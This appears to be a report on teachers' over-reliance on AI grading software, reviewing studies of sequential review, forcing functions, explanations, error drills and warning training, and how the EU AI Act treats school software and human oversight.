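People could see what the algorithm had done because teachers had recorded their grades first. Suppose Ofqual had instead sent teachers the model's grades and asked them to approve or correct each one. Many might have approved a B for a student they would have given an A. The final grades could have been almost the same, but nobody could have counted how many had been lowered, and angry students would have complained to their teachers.

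Openness let the public compare the model's grades with the teachers' and argue about which to use. It did not make the model fair, and the teachers' grades had faults too. Once the teachers' grades counted, the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third.

### Which records would reveal a hidden shift?

A school can look for a similar shift in its own decisions if it keeps records of more than the final approval. No single warning sign is conclusive, because each can have an innocent explanation.

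| Record | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First judgements, made before seeing the AI's output | Teachers regularly abandon them for the AI's answer | The AI is more accurate |
| The AI's original draft and the teacher's final version | The override rate falls over time | The drafts have improved |
| Time between opening and approving a case | Approvals take less time than reading the work would | The teacher read it earlier or on paper |
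| Reasons for approvals as well as overrides | Approvals have stock reasons or none | The cases are simple |
| Changes to thresholds, rubrics, prompts and models | Final decisions shift whenever a setting changes | The old setting was wrong |
| A sample of cases the software did not flag | Staff find serious problems that nobody had noticed | The signs appeared only later |

Review times are most useful when they are very short. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word essay, so a teacher who approves 30 such essays at 20 seconds each has probably not read them all. A long review time proves less, since she may have left the page open while doing something else.

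Schools can use a software update to test whether teachers defer to suggested grades, even if nobody recorded the teachers' own judgements first. Suppose an update raises the average suggested grade from 74 to 78 for work of the same quality, and the average final grade rises from 75 to 78.2. Then 80% of the change (3.2 of 4 points) has passed through to students' records. If the teachers had been grading by their own standard, the average final grade should have stayed near 75. The school would still need independent markers to find out whether the old or new grades were closer to what the work deserved.

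## Which review procedures reduce deference?

No study has clearly shown that a review procedure makes teachers catch more of an AI's mistakes. The most promising option is to have teachers judge the work before they see the AI's answer. However, the closest test of this, on trainee teachers, found no significant effect on their errors. Judging the work first also takes up much of the time the software is supposed to save.

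| Procedure | What the reviewer sees, and when | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent review | The AI's answer, from the start | None |
| Sequential review | The student's work first, then the AI's answer | A full judgement of every case |
| Delay or request | The AI's answer after a wait or a click | Seconds per case |
| Explanations and confidence labels | The AI's answer with its reasons or a rating of its certainty | Time to read them |
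| Empty fields | The AI's suggestions, with nothing filled in | Entering each score and comment |
| Blind second marking | A second person sees only the student's work | A second reading |
| Random audit | A second person checks a random sample | A second reading of the sample |
| Planted errors | Some deliberately wrong AI answers, without notice | Preparing the errors and undoing any that slip through |

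### Does it help to judge first?

Wang and colleagues compared sequential and concurrent review with 59 trainee teachers. Each trainee predicted the final grades of 25 students from eight facts, such as earlier grades, absences and study time. The researchers randomly assigned 29 trainees to concurrent review, in which they saw the AI's prediction from the start. The other 30 did sequential review, in which they made their own prediction, then saw the AI's and could revise.

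| | Concurrent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when trainee and AI agreed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average error when they differed | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when they agreed | 5.93 | 5.68 |
| Confidence when they differed | 5.94 | 5.26 |

The paper reports no significant effect of order on error. The estimate is −0.04 on the scale of its statistical model (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.13). Judging by the averages in the table, one unit on that scale equals roughly 0.7 points of error, so the interval runs from about 0.15 points less error with sequential review to about 0.1 points more, which would rule out a large effect in either direction.

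However, the estimate seems to describe only the predictions on which trainee and AI agreed, where the two groups had the same average error. Order could matter more when trainee and AI disagreed, and in those cases the sequential group's average error was 17% smaller. The test of whether order mattered more in those cases narrowly missed significance (−0.20, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.03). The sample is therefore too small to rule out a useful benefit when trainee and AI disagree, which is when a school would hope for one.

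It can't establish one either. A trainee in the concurrent group who copied the AI would never appear in the "differed" row, so the two groups' figures may cover different kinds of cases. The paper also doesn't report how often trainees accepted a wrong prediction. If sequential review made them follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, the effects could cancel out in the average error.

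Sequential review had a clearer effect on confidence, which it lowered (−0.77, with an interval from −1.46 to −0.12). Wang and colleagues treat this as a drawback because, in their analysis, lower confidence reduced trust in the AI, and lower trust went with larger errors. But the same analysis also linked lower confidence directly to smaller errors, and neither the direct nor the indirect path was statistically significant. A teacher who learns that a reasonably accurate system disagrees with her has good reason to be less confident.

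Studies outside teaching suggest that the timing of AI advice affects how much people defer to it. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most when shoppers saw them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not revise their opinion. If teachers behaved the same way, forming their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice would protect them from wrong advice but also make them ignore some right advice.

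If reviewers answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, how often they deferred to it would depend on how confident they were. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 27 people who answered reasoning problems before seeing the AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time when it was highest. Relying on confidence in this way works well only if confident reviewers are usually right.

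Even if sequential review does not reduce errors, it shows when people defer to the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a decision as over-reliance only if the person's first answer was right, the AI was wrong, and the person changed their answer to match it. Concurrent review can't identify over-reliance this way because there is no first answer to compare.

### Forcing people to think

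Sequential review is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, intuitive decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

The best-known test with AI is now several years old. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Two groups saw each suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of these groups also saw a notice when the AI was unsure. Three groups faced a forcing function:

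- **On demand.** They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- **Update.** They chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- **Wait.** They saw the suggestion after 30 seconds.

Taken together, the three forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with the two simpler displays, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't, so a school that adopted forcing functions might help its most careful teachers most.

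Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were especially ineffective for people who dislike effortful thinking. *Who Does What* notes that some studies have found that forcing functions worsen automation bias.

Review procedures also differ in how much time they add. A 30-second wait per essay adds 15 minutes to a set of 30, and a teacher can spend it reading the essay or checking her email. Asking her to record her own grade before seeing the AI's takes longer, but she can't do it properly without looking at the work.

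### Do explanations and confidence labels help?

An explanation helps most when checking it is easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was the case. A list of the marks awarded for each step of a long sum could be easy enough to check. A paragraph explaining why an essay is "well argued" probably would not be, because the teacher has to read the essay anyway to check the paragraph.

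Some evidence also supports confidence labels. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Asking people to rate their own confidence changed little. People still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

*Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) tested both kinds of display with 14 experienced primary school maths teachers. The teachers used TC-MAG, a system that marks short maths answers and labels its confidence in each mark "high" or "low". All 14 worked for Geniebook, the Singapore education company that funded the research and employs two of the three researchers.

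Each teacher marked 32 students' answers in two blocks of 16, with 15 minutes per block. They could mark each answer unaided or ask to see the AI's mark, then accept or change it. In one block, the AI's marks came with a staged explanation, which set out the marking rules, the rubric and the reasoning for each step. In the other, they came with a short summary of why the AI had deducted marks. Four of the 16 AI marks in each block were wrong.

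The table covers only the answers for which teachers chose to see the AI's mark.

| Explanation | AI's confidence label | Wrong marks changed | Right marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | High | 57% | 95% |
| Staged | Low | 62% | 86% |
| Summarised | High | 64% | 87% |
| Summarised | Low | 69% | 64% |

Even when they could see the AI's full reasoning, teachers accepted 43% of the wrong marks labeled high-confidence. Some said a mark seemed likely to be correct because the AI was using the right rubric. When shown summaries instead, teachers accepted slightly fewer wrong marks but changed more correct ones.

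### What does a likelihood ratio of 11.5 mean?

The paper's main argument for staged explanations is a likelihood ratio of 11.5, compared with 4.60 for summaries. The ratio measures how strongly a teacher's decision to change a mark suggests that the mark was wrong:

**Likelihood ratio** = share of wrong marks changed ÷ share of right marks changed

Multiplying the odds that a mark was wrong by the ratio gives the odds that it was wrong given that a teacher changed it. In the researchers' test on 2,000 answers, TC-MAG got about 10% of marks wrong, so the odds that any given mark is wrong are 1 to 9. If a teacher who saw a staged explanation changes a mark, the odds that it was wrong rise to 11.5 to 9, or 56%. If the teacher saw a summary, they rise only to 4.6 to 9, or 34%, so about two of every three changes would replace a correct mark.

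If every change to a wrong mark corrects it, teachers remove more errors than they add only when the odds that a mark is wrong are greater than 1 divided by the ratio. That threshold is an AI error rate of about 8% with staged explanations and about 18% with summaries. At TC-MAG's error rate of 10%, teachers' changes would slightly reduce the number of errors with staged explanations but increase it with summaries.

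Teachers can have a high ratio and still miss most errors. A teacher who changes 23% of wrong marks and 2% of right ones also has a ratio of 11.5, although she accepts 77% of the AI's mistakes. A school worried about automation bias should look at the share of wrong marks changed, and the summaries did slightly better on that measure.

Neither difference is reliable. Each block contained only two wrong marks with a high-confidence label, so the 14 teachers made at most 28 decisions about such marks with each type of explanation. The gap between 57% and 64% is about two decisions. Only one right mark in each block had a low-confidence label, so the 64% in the bottom row is based on at most 14 decisions. No group saw the AI's marks without an explanation, so the study can't show that either type was better than none.

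Staged explanations seemed to save time on questions worth three or four marks, which teachers marked faster with them than unaided. Summaries were quickest for one- and two-mark questions. On three- and four-mark questions, however, teachers who opened a summary and then changed the mark took 15 to 20 seconds longer than with a staged explanation. Teachers rated the workload of the two versions almost equally. Some valued the staged version as a record to show a parent who questions a mark.

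### Does it help to leave the boxes empty?

BusyBee, the grading assistant described earlier, fills in the teacher's score and comment boxes. FeedbackWriter, the tool tested in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, leaves them empty. For each item on the rubric, it highlights the relevant sentences in the essay, indicates whether the student has met the requirement, and suggests a comment. The marker must click to insert the comment or write a different one, and must enter the score.

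The researchers tested FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. They randomly assigned the assistants and their classes to use either FeedbackWriter or a similar tool without AI for the first assignment, then swapped the groups for the second. Students submitted a draft, received comments and revised it.

Students whose assistants had used FeedbackWriter scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on their revisions than students whose assistants had not. The difference was about 5 percentage points on the rubric, or roughly two more requirements met. On a later test of the same economics material, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. The assistants spent about as long on marking with the AI as without it.

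A language model scored the revisions using the same method that FeedbackWriter uses to judge essays, so the scoring could have favoured students who had received the tool's advice. An expert checked 60 essays and agreed with the model on 84.6% of 2,100 judgements. This makes the scores reasonably credible, but essays revised to fit the AI's criteria could still have had a small advantage. The later test avoided this problem because people marked it without knowing each student's group.

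The trial measured whether students benefited, and the researchers planted no errors for the assistants to catch. The assistants changed 11.3% of the AI's judgements about whether students had met the requirements and kept the rest. If the AI was as accurate on those essays as on the 60 that the expert checked, about 15 in every 100 of its judgements were wrong. Even if every change was a correction, about 4 of those 15 errors would have remained, or roughly a quarter. The share would be higher if some of the changes were mistakes.

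The trial also can't show that the empty boxes mattered, because it had no group with the boxes already filled in. The assistants could see the AI's judgements from the start, so this was concurrent review. In interviews, they said they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's judgements, but nobody recorded those first judgements. Empty boxes do at least prevent assistants from sending a student a comment they haven't chosen.

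### Second marking and random audits

In blind second marking, a second teacher marks the same work without seeing the first teacher's grade or the AI's, so neither can influence the second grade. Schools and exam boards used second marking long before AI. None of the studies here tested whether the procedure makes the first teacher defer less to software.

Blind marking misses any mistake that both markers make if a senior teacher reviews only their disagreements. Uma and colleagues used this procedure to compare TC-MAG with people. On four-mark questions, the teachers' marks matched the reference marks only 72% of the time. They had produced the reference marks in much the same way, except that a senior teacher verified every mark.

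The same problem arises if a school reviews only the cases where a teacher and the AI disagree. People and AI often make the same mistakes, as the tutors and the AI did in the study by Chen and colleagues, so an audit should include some cases where they agree.

Automatic warnings are a poor substitute for checking a random sample. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used in two university maths courses in Brussels. The AI graded every answer five times, then a person saw all five scores with the AI's reasoning and accepted or overruled the highest score. The researchers hoped that large differences between the five scores would reveal mistakes, but they found no cutoff that reliably separated real errors from harmless variation.

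The researchers also had teaching assistants grade a random subset without seeing the AI's scores. Schools could do the same to learn what people would have decided without the AI. In a separate comparison with six graders, seeing the AI's scores reduced the typical gap between a grader's score and the AI's but left the average gap about the same. The researchers consider this consistent with anchoring. About 3% of the AI's scores were far from the human grader's, so they insist on human checks.

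Even with those checks, grading with the AI took 23% less time than grading without it, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 41%. The graders saw the AI's scores from the start, so sequential review would probably save less.

Blind marking takes longer when the second marker needs more detail. The expert who checked the 60 economics essays spent about 13 minutes on each, or more than 13 hours in total, because each essay had 35 requirements. At five minutes per essay, marking a class set of 30 again would take two and a half hours.

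A random audit takes less work but can miss problems. If 3 of 30 final grades are wrong and a colleague re-marks 5 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is only 43%. If ten teachers each submitted 5 essays, their department would have 50, of which about 5 would have wrong grades at the same error rate. That is enough to suggest a problem, but 5 essays per teacher are too few to compare one teacher with another.

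### Should schools plant errors?

Planting errors measures over-reliance more directly, because the school knows in advance which outputs are wrong. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose doing this routinely, and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. An organisation would alter some of the AI's answers, see whether staff reject them, undo any harm and explain the exercise afterwards. Staff who missed the errors would first get a warning, then training if they kept missing them.

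Hunter and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. Researchers have planted errors to study teachers, as in the Greek grading experiment, but none of the studies here tested regular drills in schools. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, turn to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor, or start rejecting good advice.

In a school, a wrong grade planted as a test could also reach a student if nobody catches it. The simplest solution is to use old, anonymous essays in a practice set. Teachers would know that they were being tested and might check more carefully than usual, so the results would probably overstate how many errors they normally catch. Planting errors in real grading would be more realistic, but someone would have to correct every missed error before the school released the grades.

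The practice set should also contain plenty of correct grades, and the school should count how often teachers change them. Otherwise a teacher could get a perfect score by rejecting every grade.

One drill is weak evidence about one teacher. If she misses 2 of 5 planted errors, her true over-reliance rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 85%. If 20 teachers miss 40 of 100, the plausible range for the group is about 30% to 50%. Drills are therefore better for comparing procedures than for warning individual teachers, as Hunter and colleagues suggest. A school could show half its teachers the AI's grades from the start and the other half only after they have recorded their own, then compare how many planted errors each group accepts.

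### A worked example for one class set

Suppose a teacher has 30 essays of about 500 words. Without AI, she needs 5 minutes to read and grade each one and 4 minutes to write a comment, or 4.5 hours for the set. These times are invented, and a school should replace them with its own.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| 1. The teacher reads each essay and records a grade. The software hides its grade and comment until she has done so. | 30 × 5 = 150 minutes |
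| 2. The software reveals its grades. She reopens the essays where the two grades differ by 5 points or more, say 8 of them. | 8 × 4 = 32 minutes |
| 3. She checks and edits the AI's draft comments while she still remembers the essays. | 30 × 2 = 60 minutes |
| 4. A colleague grades 3 essays chosen at random, without seeing either grade. | 3 × 5 = 15 minutes |
| 5. The two teachers discuss any differences. | 10 minutes |
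| **Total** | **267 minutes** |

Suppose a teacher gives an essay 70 and the software gives it 80. She rereads it using the rubric. The software correctly identified a counterargument she had overlooked, but it also gave credit for a source the student never used. She settles on 72 and writes one line explaining why. The school should ask for that line whether she changes her grade or keeps it. The software stores her first grade, its own grade and her final grade, so the school can calculate how far she moves towards the AI's grades over a term.

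This procedure takes almost as long as marking without AI, so its benefits would have to come from a second opinion on each grade and perhaps fuller comments. If the teacher instead saw the AI's grades from the start and spent 4 minutes on each essay and 2 on each comment, she would finish in 3 hours. Protecting her judgement therefore adds about an hour and a half per class set, or more than 7 hours for a teacher with five classes.

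A school that can't spare that time could use sequential review for 10 essays chosen at random and concurrent review for the other 20. With the same comments, second marking and discussion, and 3 essays to reopen, this would take about 3 hours and 50 minutes. It would also continually test for deference. If her final grades are consistently closer to the AI's when she sees its grade first, seeing that grade is influencing her. One class set is too small to show this, but a term's worth from a whole department might be enough. But students in the same class would get different levels of protection against deference, so the school should use the full procedure for any grade that counts towards a qualification.

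## Do warnings and training help?

Warnings and training sometimes help people resist an AI's mistakes, but the benefits are often small or uncertain. The trials below tested doctors, students and online volunteers rather than practicing teachers.

General AI literacy training covers how AI systems work and why they fail. People who are warned about a system learn that it makes mistakes, and perhaps how often. Error-specific training covers the tasks the system tends to get wrong, so it can help a teacher decide which grades to doubt.

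### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

An AI's errors can mislead professionals even after long training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

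In the summer of 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half had access to error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given suggestions with some errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

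Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial shows that AI errors can still mislead people after training. The training may have helped, though, because untrained doctors might have done even worse.

The 14-point gap also overstates the harm from bad advice if good advice helped the comparison group. Suppose a doctor would score 75% on a case alone, 85% with a correct suggestion and 65% with a wrong one. A trial like this would record a gap of 20 points, but the wrong suggestion would lower the doctor's score by only 10 points compared with working alone.

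### Can a short lesson help students?

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a much shorter lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of secondary school. Nineteen students, chosen at random, took about four minutes to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction. All of them then tried eight maths puzzles and were shown ChatGPT's answers on the screen, four right and four wrong.

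| | Full lesson | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the difference in under-reliance was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the lesson's effect on over-reliance anywhere between a decrease of 27 percentage points and an increase of 13, so the data support a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title.

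If these averages are right, the lesson prevented about 7 errors for every 100 wrong answers ChatGPT gave and caused about 18 for every 100 right ones. It would therefore cause more errors than it prevented unless more than about 71% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong (17.7 ÷ (17.7 + 7.2)).

Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that students who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. They did so only 22 times out of 69 (32%), and guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Many students probably could not solve these puzzles even when they were sceptical of ChatGPT.

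Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students. Short lessons may therefore work in some settings.

A longer lesson with practice gave better results in France. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 students, mostly aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop, where small groups predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

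Two days later, all 116 students solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information. After using one of these incomplete prompts, students who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

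The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. The final sample also excluded 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

### What happens when people know the AI makes mistakes?

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments with university students and online volunteers, not clinicians. Participants sorted pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, based on whether each sample had more dark or light cells.

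A simulated AI suggested a label for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about 10 of them, and these always had the same nearly even mix of dark and light cells. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. (The figures for the second experiment average two equally large subgroups.)

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
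|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | The AI is wrong 20% of the time | 13% | 7% |
| | The AI is right 80% of the time | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 online volunteers) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 online volunteers) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

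The warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, by about 12 percentage points. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, and people who received it still made eight times as many errors as those who worked alone. A rough interval for the warning's effect in the third experiment runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 9. That range includes the 12-point fall, so the two results may differ only by chance.

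Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. The averages in the first experiment are consistent with this advice, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% right" was not statistically significant.

They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning stopped people from copying the AI's mistakes after the AI was turned off. They point out that people who had received the warning no longer differed significantly from those who had never used the AI, while people without the warning did. But the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other (15% against 24%).

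The warnings did little visible harm. In the first two experiments, participants who received them did about as well as the others on samples that the AI labelled correctly.

Another study found that telling people to be sceptical can worsen their performance. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked 131 people to sort abstract shapes or tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Participants told to stay sceptical and review every piece of AI advice performed worse than those given neutral information. Peters told Paderborn University that the instruction hardly affected how people used the advice, so excessive distrust may not explain the result.

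A warning about a particular answer may be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and six cases. ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic-light signal and numerical rating for each suggestion. Three other language models supplied the ratings.

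This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the suggestions (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which part of the display helped. The traffic light could also mislead doctors if all the models made the same mistake.

### Does it help to learn where the AI fails?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people about the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, an old language model. Most were doctoral students in language technology or their friends. Before and after the lesson, they decided whether they would use the AI for each of the same 20 multiple-choice questions.

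After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the AI would fail. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same questions and descriptions of the AI's weaknesses, but found no improvement in how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help.

Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Suppose a teacher learns that her marking software often misjudges geometry proofs. If she has forgotten how the proof works, she may correctly doubt the software's mark and still be unable to give a better one. She would then be better at predicting the software's errors without marking her students' work more accurately.

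Stringham and colleagues argue that prediction is the better test of teaching because it separates knowing when to doubt the AI from being able to do the task. That is reasonable for judging a lesson, but a school that wants fewer wrong grades also has to measure how accurate its grades are.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The lesson also made predictions worse on some topics. Participants' success at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Some participants seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that didn't match them.

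Error-specific teaching can work only if the errors form a pattern that people can recognise. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching:

**Coverage** = AI errors of this type ÷ all AI errors

**Error ratio** = wrong answers of this type ÷ right answers of this type

In an invented example, software marks 1,000 maths answers, 100 of them incorrectly. Of the 150 answers that include a graph, it marks 50 incorrectly and 100 correctly. For answers with graphs, coverage is 50% (50 of the 100 errors) and the error ratio is 0.5 (50 incorrect marks to 100 correct ones). A teacher who rechecks only the answers with graphs will look at 15% of all answers and see half of the errors.

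Real errors may be more scattered. On a set of 4,900 school maths problems, the researchers looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5. They found five for GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 37.6% of its errors, and only one for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11.2%. A teacher who learned that one pattern would still have no guidance on the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

### Why do the results differ?

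A general warning can make people reject more advice without helping them choose which advice to reject. The table compares Teacher B, the invented teacher from the first section who responded this way, with a teacher who gets better at spotting wrong grades. Each reviews 100 grades, 10 of which are wrong.

| Teacher | Wrong grades accepted | Right grades replaced with wrong ones | Final errors |
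|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| More sceptical of every grade (Teacher B) | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Better at spotting wrong grades | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Both changes reduce over-reliance by the same amount, but only one reduces the total number of errors.

Warnings probably also work better when people can do the task themselves. Vicente and Matute's volunteers made very few errors without the AI, so a warning could prompt them to look again and see the right answer. Many of the Estonian students could not solve the puzzles, so they had little basis for deciding which of ChatGPT's answers to reject. This explanation is untested, since the two studies also differed in the participants, the warnings and how often the AI was wrong. It also cannot explain why the warning did so little in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, where the task was just as easy.

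The choice of outcome also matters. Clerc and colleagues found a large difference in how often students asked follow-up questions but only a small one in their scores. A study that measured only one of these would give a very different impression of the workshop.

### What carries over to teachers?

The trial with doctors suggests that completing an AI course does not prove a teacher can supervise grading software. Like teachers, the doctors were professionals working in their own field, and many still followed bad suggestions. But the size of the effect can't be applied to teachers, because diagnosing a written case differs from marking an essay.

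Warnings are more likely to help when staff can check the AI's answer. For example, a maths teacher who is told that the software misreads fractions can look at the student's working. A counsellor warned that dropout scores are often wrong can't check a score in the same way, and might start ignoring them all.

It is also unclear how long a warning's effect lasts. Vicente and Matute's online experiments took about 14 minutes, while a teacher may see the same notice every day for a year and stop reading it.

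The Greek team is developing a course for teachers on overseeing AI. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School in August 2026 that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". She wants to show teachers how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong, and to get them into the habit of challenging the software. The team also plans to test whether simple, cheap measures change how educators use AI. It had not announced any results for the course.

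Such a course could use the team's own finding about harsh grades. Teachers might grade a piece of work, see a harsh grade labelled as an AI suggestion, and then find out whether they moved their own grade too far towards it. This would teach them about their own errors as well as the software's.

A school can judge an existing course by what teachers do in it. If they only learn how language models work and how to write prompts, the course teaches much the same things as the doctors' training. To prepare teachers to review grades, it should also have them examine right and wrong outputs from the software they use, then tell them which were right.

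Teachers' opinions of a course are a poor measure of whether it works. The Estonian students who read the full lesson felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but they rejected more of its correct answers. In the French study, students' answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with their scores (r = 0.01). Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance more. In the Greek experiment, teachers who were confident with technology were not visibly less influenced by harsh AI grades.

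A better test is the practice set with planted errors described earlier, using work that did not appear in the training. The school could train half its teachers first, test everyone, then train the rest. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether any benefit lasts.

The school would also have to update the training when the software changes. A teacher who has learned to distrust the software's marks for graphs may keep overriding them after an update fixes the problem, and miss a new fault elsewhere.

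## What do laws and school policies require of the human reviewer?

All the rules compared here give a person some role in the decision, and several require that person to be trained or to have the power to change the outcome. None requires a school to show that its reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

### Which school software is high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, Annex III covers software intended to admit students or assign them to schools and programmes, evaluate what they have learned, assess which level of education they should receive, or detect prohibited behaviour during tests.

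A company can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a teacher approve every output. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the category depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. A grading assistant, such as BusyBee, that drafts marks for a teacher to approve would therefore be high-risk if the marks count towards a final grade.

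The table shows how the European Commission treats several kinds of school software. The examples come from the draft guidelines and from *Education and vocational training*, a Commission web page for companies and schools.

| What the software is for | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Proposing grades that count towards a final result | Yes |
| Reporting on students' progress, if the teacher uses the reports for final grades | Yes |
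| Recommending a placement and level of support for a student with special needs | Yes |
| Watching for cheating during an exam | Yes |
| Giving feedback that does not affect grades | No |
| Showing teachers how engaged students are and how they are progressing | No |
| Checking homework for plagiarism | No |
| Monitoring behaviour in corridors and cafeterias | No, unless it identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data |

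AI-writing detectors are not among the examples, but they probably fall outside the category because, like plagiarism checkers, they analyse work that students did unsupervised. Cameras that scan corridors for weapons would usually fall outside it too. The Act's oversight duties would therefore not cover most of the false accusations and false alarms described earlier.

Dropout scores are harder to classify. A score that only alerts a counsellor resembles the progress reports that the Commission excludes from the high-risk category, but software intended to sort students into separate programmes would be high-risk.

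The draft may also be narrower than the law. It covers evaluations of learning only when they feed into a grade or qualification, and leaves out programs that adjust the difficulty of lessons to a student's performance. But Annex III includes evaluations "used to steer the learning process", which fairly describes what such programs do. Guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could read the category more broadly.

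Some systems on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category, for instance if they only improve the result of a task a person has already completed. In one of the Commission's examples, a proctor suspects a student of cheating in an online test, then asks an AI to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. The Commission treats the AI as less risky here because the proctor judged first. However, a proctor who already suspects a student may be quick to believe a report that confirms the suspicion. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's behaviour, and analysing a student's typing for signs of cheating looks very much like profiling.

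Sequential review of grades would probably not qualify for this exemption. The draft excludes systems that produce a materially different result from the person's, and an AI that grades work after the teacher does will sometimes give a materially different grade.

### What must the company and the school do?

Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight and names automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must reach its users in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

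- understand its capabilities and limitations,
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output,
- interpret the output correctly,
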